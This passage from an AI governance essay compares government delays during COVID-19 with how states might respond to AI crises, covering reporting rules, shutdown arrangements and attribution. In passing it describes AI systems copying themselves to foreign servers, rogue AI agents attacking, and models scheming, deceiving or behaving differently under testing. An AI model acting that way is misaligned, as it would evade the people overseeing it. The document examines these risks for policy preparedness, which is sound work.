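In some crises the slowest government determines the outcome. Suppose someone has published the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), or a system has copied itself to rented servers in dozens of countries. A single country that fails to act can undo the work of the rest, just as one with uncontrolled infections could keep exporting the virus. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. The relevant COVID-19 data are those for the slowest governments, including the ones that took more than 33 days and the ones that never passed 80. The median is a poor guide to when such a crisis would end.

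In other crises, only one or two governments need to act to stop the system. If it runs solely on its developer's computers or in a few data centres, the government of the country where those computers are can order a shutdown, and other governments need only deal with the damage. At present that country would usually be the United States or China, where, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, the companies behind the most advanced AI are concentrated.

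The outcome of an AI crisis that crosses borders would depend on how quickly China and the United States acted, so the differences among the 148 countries are nearly irrelevant. In 2020 China sealed off Wuhan 23 days after the city's health authorities reported the first cluster, while the United States never passed 80 on the index. Two cases are too few to forecast from, especially since each government sees AI as a contest with the other.

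Which kind of crisis is more likely depends on how far dangerous models spread. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* cites Jess Whittlestone and Tommy Shaffer of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who accept that AI models "could be widely proliferated within a few years". Somani and colleagues point out that people can modify open-source models with little oversight. A few governments could contain most failures if the most capable models stay on their developers' servers, but the speed of the slowest government matters more if comparable models are free to download.

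A crisis can also change from one kind to the other while governments deliberate. On day 1 a dangerous system may be confined to one company's data centre. If it copies itself elsewhere on day 10, or someone steals a copy, every government has to help. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he calls for immediate investment in resilience, to limit what such a system could attack. A host government's delay could therefore do far more harm than the table suggests, because it could make control impossible to regain.

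The host government may not know where to look. No US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, according to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy.

### No laboratory test and no case count

Laboratories could test for the COVID-19 virus within weeks of the first reports, and governments published daily case counts. The counts missed most infections, but everyone could see them rise. AI failures have no equivalent test or count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Assessing them takes judgement, because no test result can establish that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Somani and colleagues add that models may behave differently when someone is testing them.

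The early signs may also be in a private company's records, as they were after the Medicare breach, when OpenAI did not notice them for 54 days. Even a company that looks carefully sees only part of what happens. A developer might see that its model helped someone with a chemical weapon but not what the person did next, while a hospital would see the patients but not the conversation. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists this partial visibility as one of three conditions that together justify raising the alarm before anyone is harmed. The other two are a short time in which to intervene and a high probability of severe, irreversible harm if nobody does.

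International health law requires governments to notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list of reportable events for AI: a model helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. Most current AI reporting rules apply only after someone has suffered harm.

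One paper tested its eight criteria for deciding on an international response against ten incidents. Five of the incidents called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well where harm builds up from many small cases. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, each of which might rate as minor on a severity scale. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

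Harms like these have no first case, so nobody could calculate a response lag for them. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which accept a normal level of fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. The lag would then be measured from the day a harm passed its tolerance, but companies and regulators would first have to agree on what to count.

Closures were also easy to copy. Every government knew what closing a school meant, could order it under existing law and could watch other countries do it first. No AI measure is as familiar. A government without AI companies of its own could block a foreign service or disconnect a local data centre, but it would have no example to follow for when to do this, how widely or for how long. If other countries' examples influenced when each government acted in March 2020, governments should take longer to act without them, particularly strong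 democracies, which seem to have been the most reluctant to go first.

Agreeing on measures in advance could partly make up for this. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments and companies to prepare for a crisis by developing shutdown procedures, automatic "circuit breakers" and ways of distributing patches. Chatham House also suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI. It could do this without waiting for a treaty.

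Governments would probably also have to establish who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need. Governments could close schools without knowing where the COVID-19 virus came from. But an attack by a rogue system calls for cooperation with other governments, while one by a hostile state might call for retaliation, so a government that can't tell which it faces may well delay its response.

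### What could make an AI crisis easier

A lockdown requires millions of people to change how they live, while a few engineers can shut down an AI model on its developer's servers. The government doesn't need to persuade the public, police the streets or feed people who can't go to work, as Rwanda's government did. The doubts about public consent that held back British advisers would not arise if the measure affected only one company. A developer can also patch or withdraw every copy of a model it controls, which nobody can do to a virus.

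Wilkinson and colleagues think it is easier to coordinate a response to a narrow technical crisis than to a broad one, because a narrow crisis raises the standing of people who know how to fix the problem. During WannaCry, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its expertise allowed it to coordinate the response with private firms, largely through informal contacts. The response to an AI incident that affected one kind of software in one sector might be similarly easy to coordinate.

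This advantage shrinks as people come to depend on AI. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if the major AI providers all failed at once, banks, hospitals and food distribution could fail with them. Deliberately shutting those providers down could do the same damage, and ministers might hesitate over it as they did over lockdowns. Developers also have commercial reasons to resist a shutdown.

Having few decision-makers is also a risk. In 2020 each government could respond to COVID-19 without waiting for the others. If only one country can switch off a dangerous AI system, all the others have to wait for its decision, however quickly their governments can act.

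### Are the COVID-19 lags a floor?

The COVID-19 lags could be read as the minimum time governments need to react to a crisis. Governments took about three weeks to impose drastic measures against a virus, even with laboratory tests, a world health agency and a long history of epidemics to guide them. If so, they would be unlikely to act faster against something unfamiliar. Krakovna's argument supports this reading, since she saw governments' failure to take cheap precautions against a widely recognised risk as a bad sign for how they would handle a less tangible one.

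However, the data don't establish the shortest time in which governments can respond. Many governments took less burdensome precautions before their first recorded case, which suggests that they act sooner when a measure is easier to bear. A three-week lag also includes time when governments chose to wait. New Zealand entered a full lockdown four days after announcing its alert levels.

Governments may also get faster with practice, as Krakovna thought they had by the time of Omicron. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. Governments would then get practice at responding, but only from incidents they can recover from. They can also prepare to act before they are certain. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, argues that uncertainty about AI threats is a reason to keep policymakers informed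 and ready to respond quickly.

Pessimists can make the opposite objection, that the floor makes three weeks look like a realistic estimate. The count leaves out undetected spread and the governments that never passed 80, and most of those that did had already seen the outbreaks in Wuhan and Italy. It is also unclear who would declare an international AI emergency. The WHO could declare one for COVID-19 in January 2020, while *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who decides that an AI incident has become international.

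Both objections are sound, but they concern different parts of the delay. A government has to learn of a danger, decide what to do and then carry it out, and the COVID-19 lags mostly measure the time spent deciding. Two to five weeks is a reasonable guess for a costly, unfamiliar measure that nobody has rehearsed, though many governments would take longer. That estimate is much too long for a cheap measure that an official already has the authority to order. We can learn almost nothing from the lags about how long a government takes to learn of an AI incident, and that step made up most of the delay in the Medicare case.
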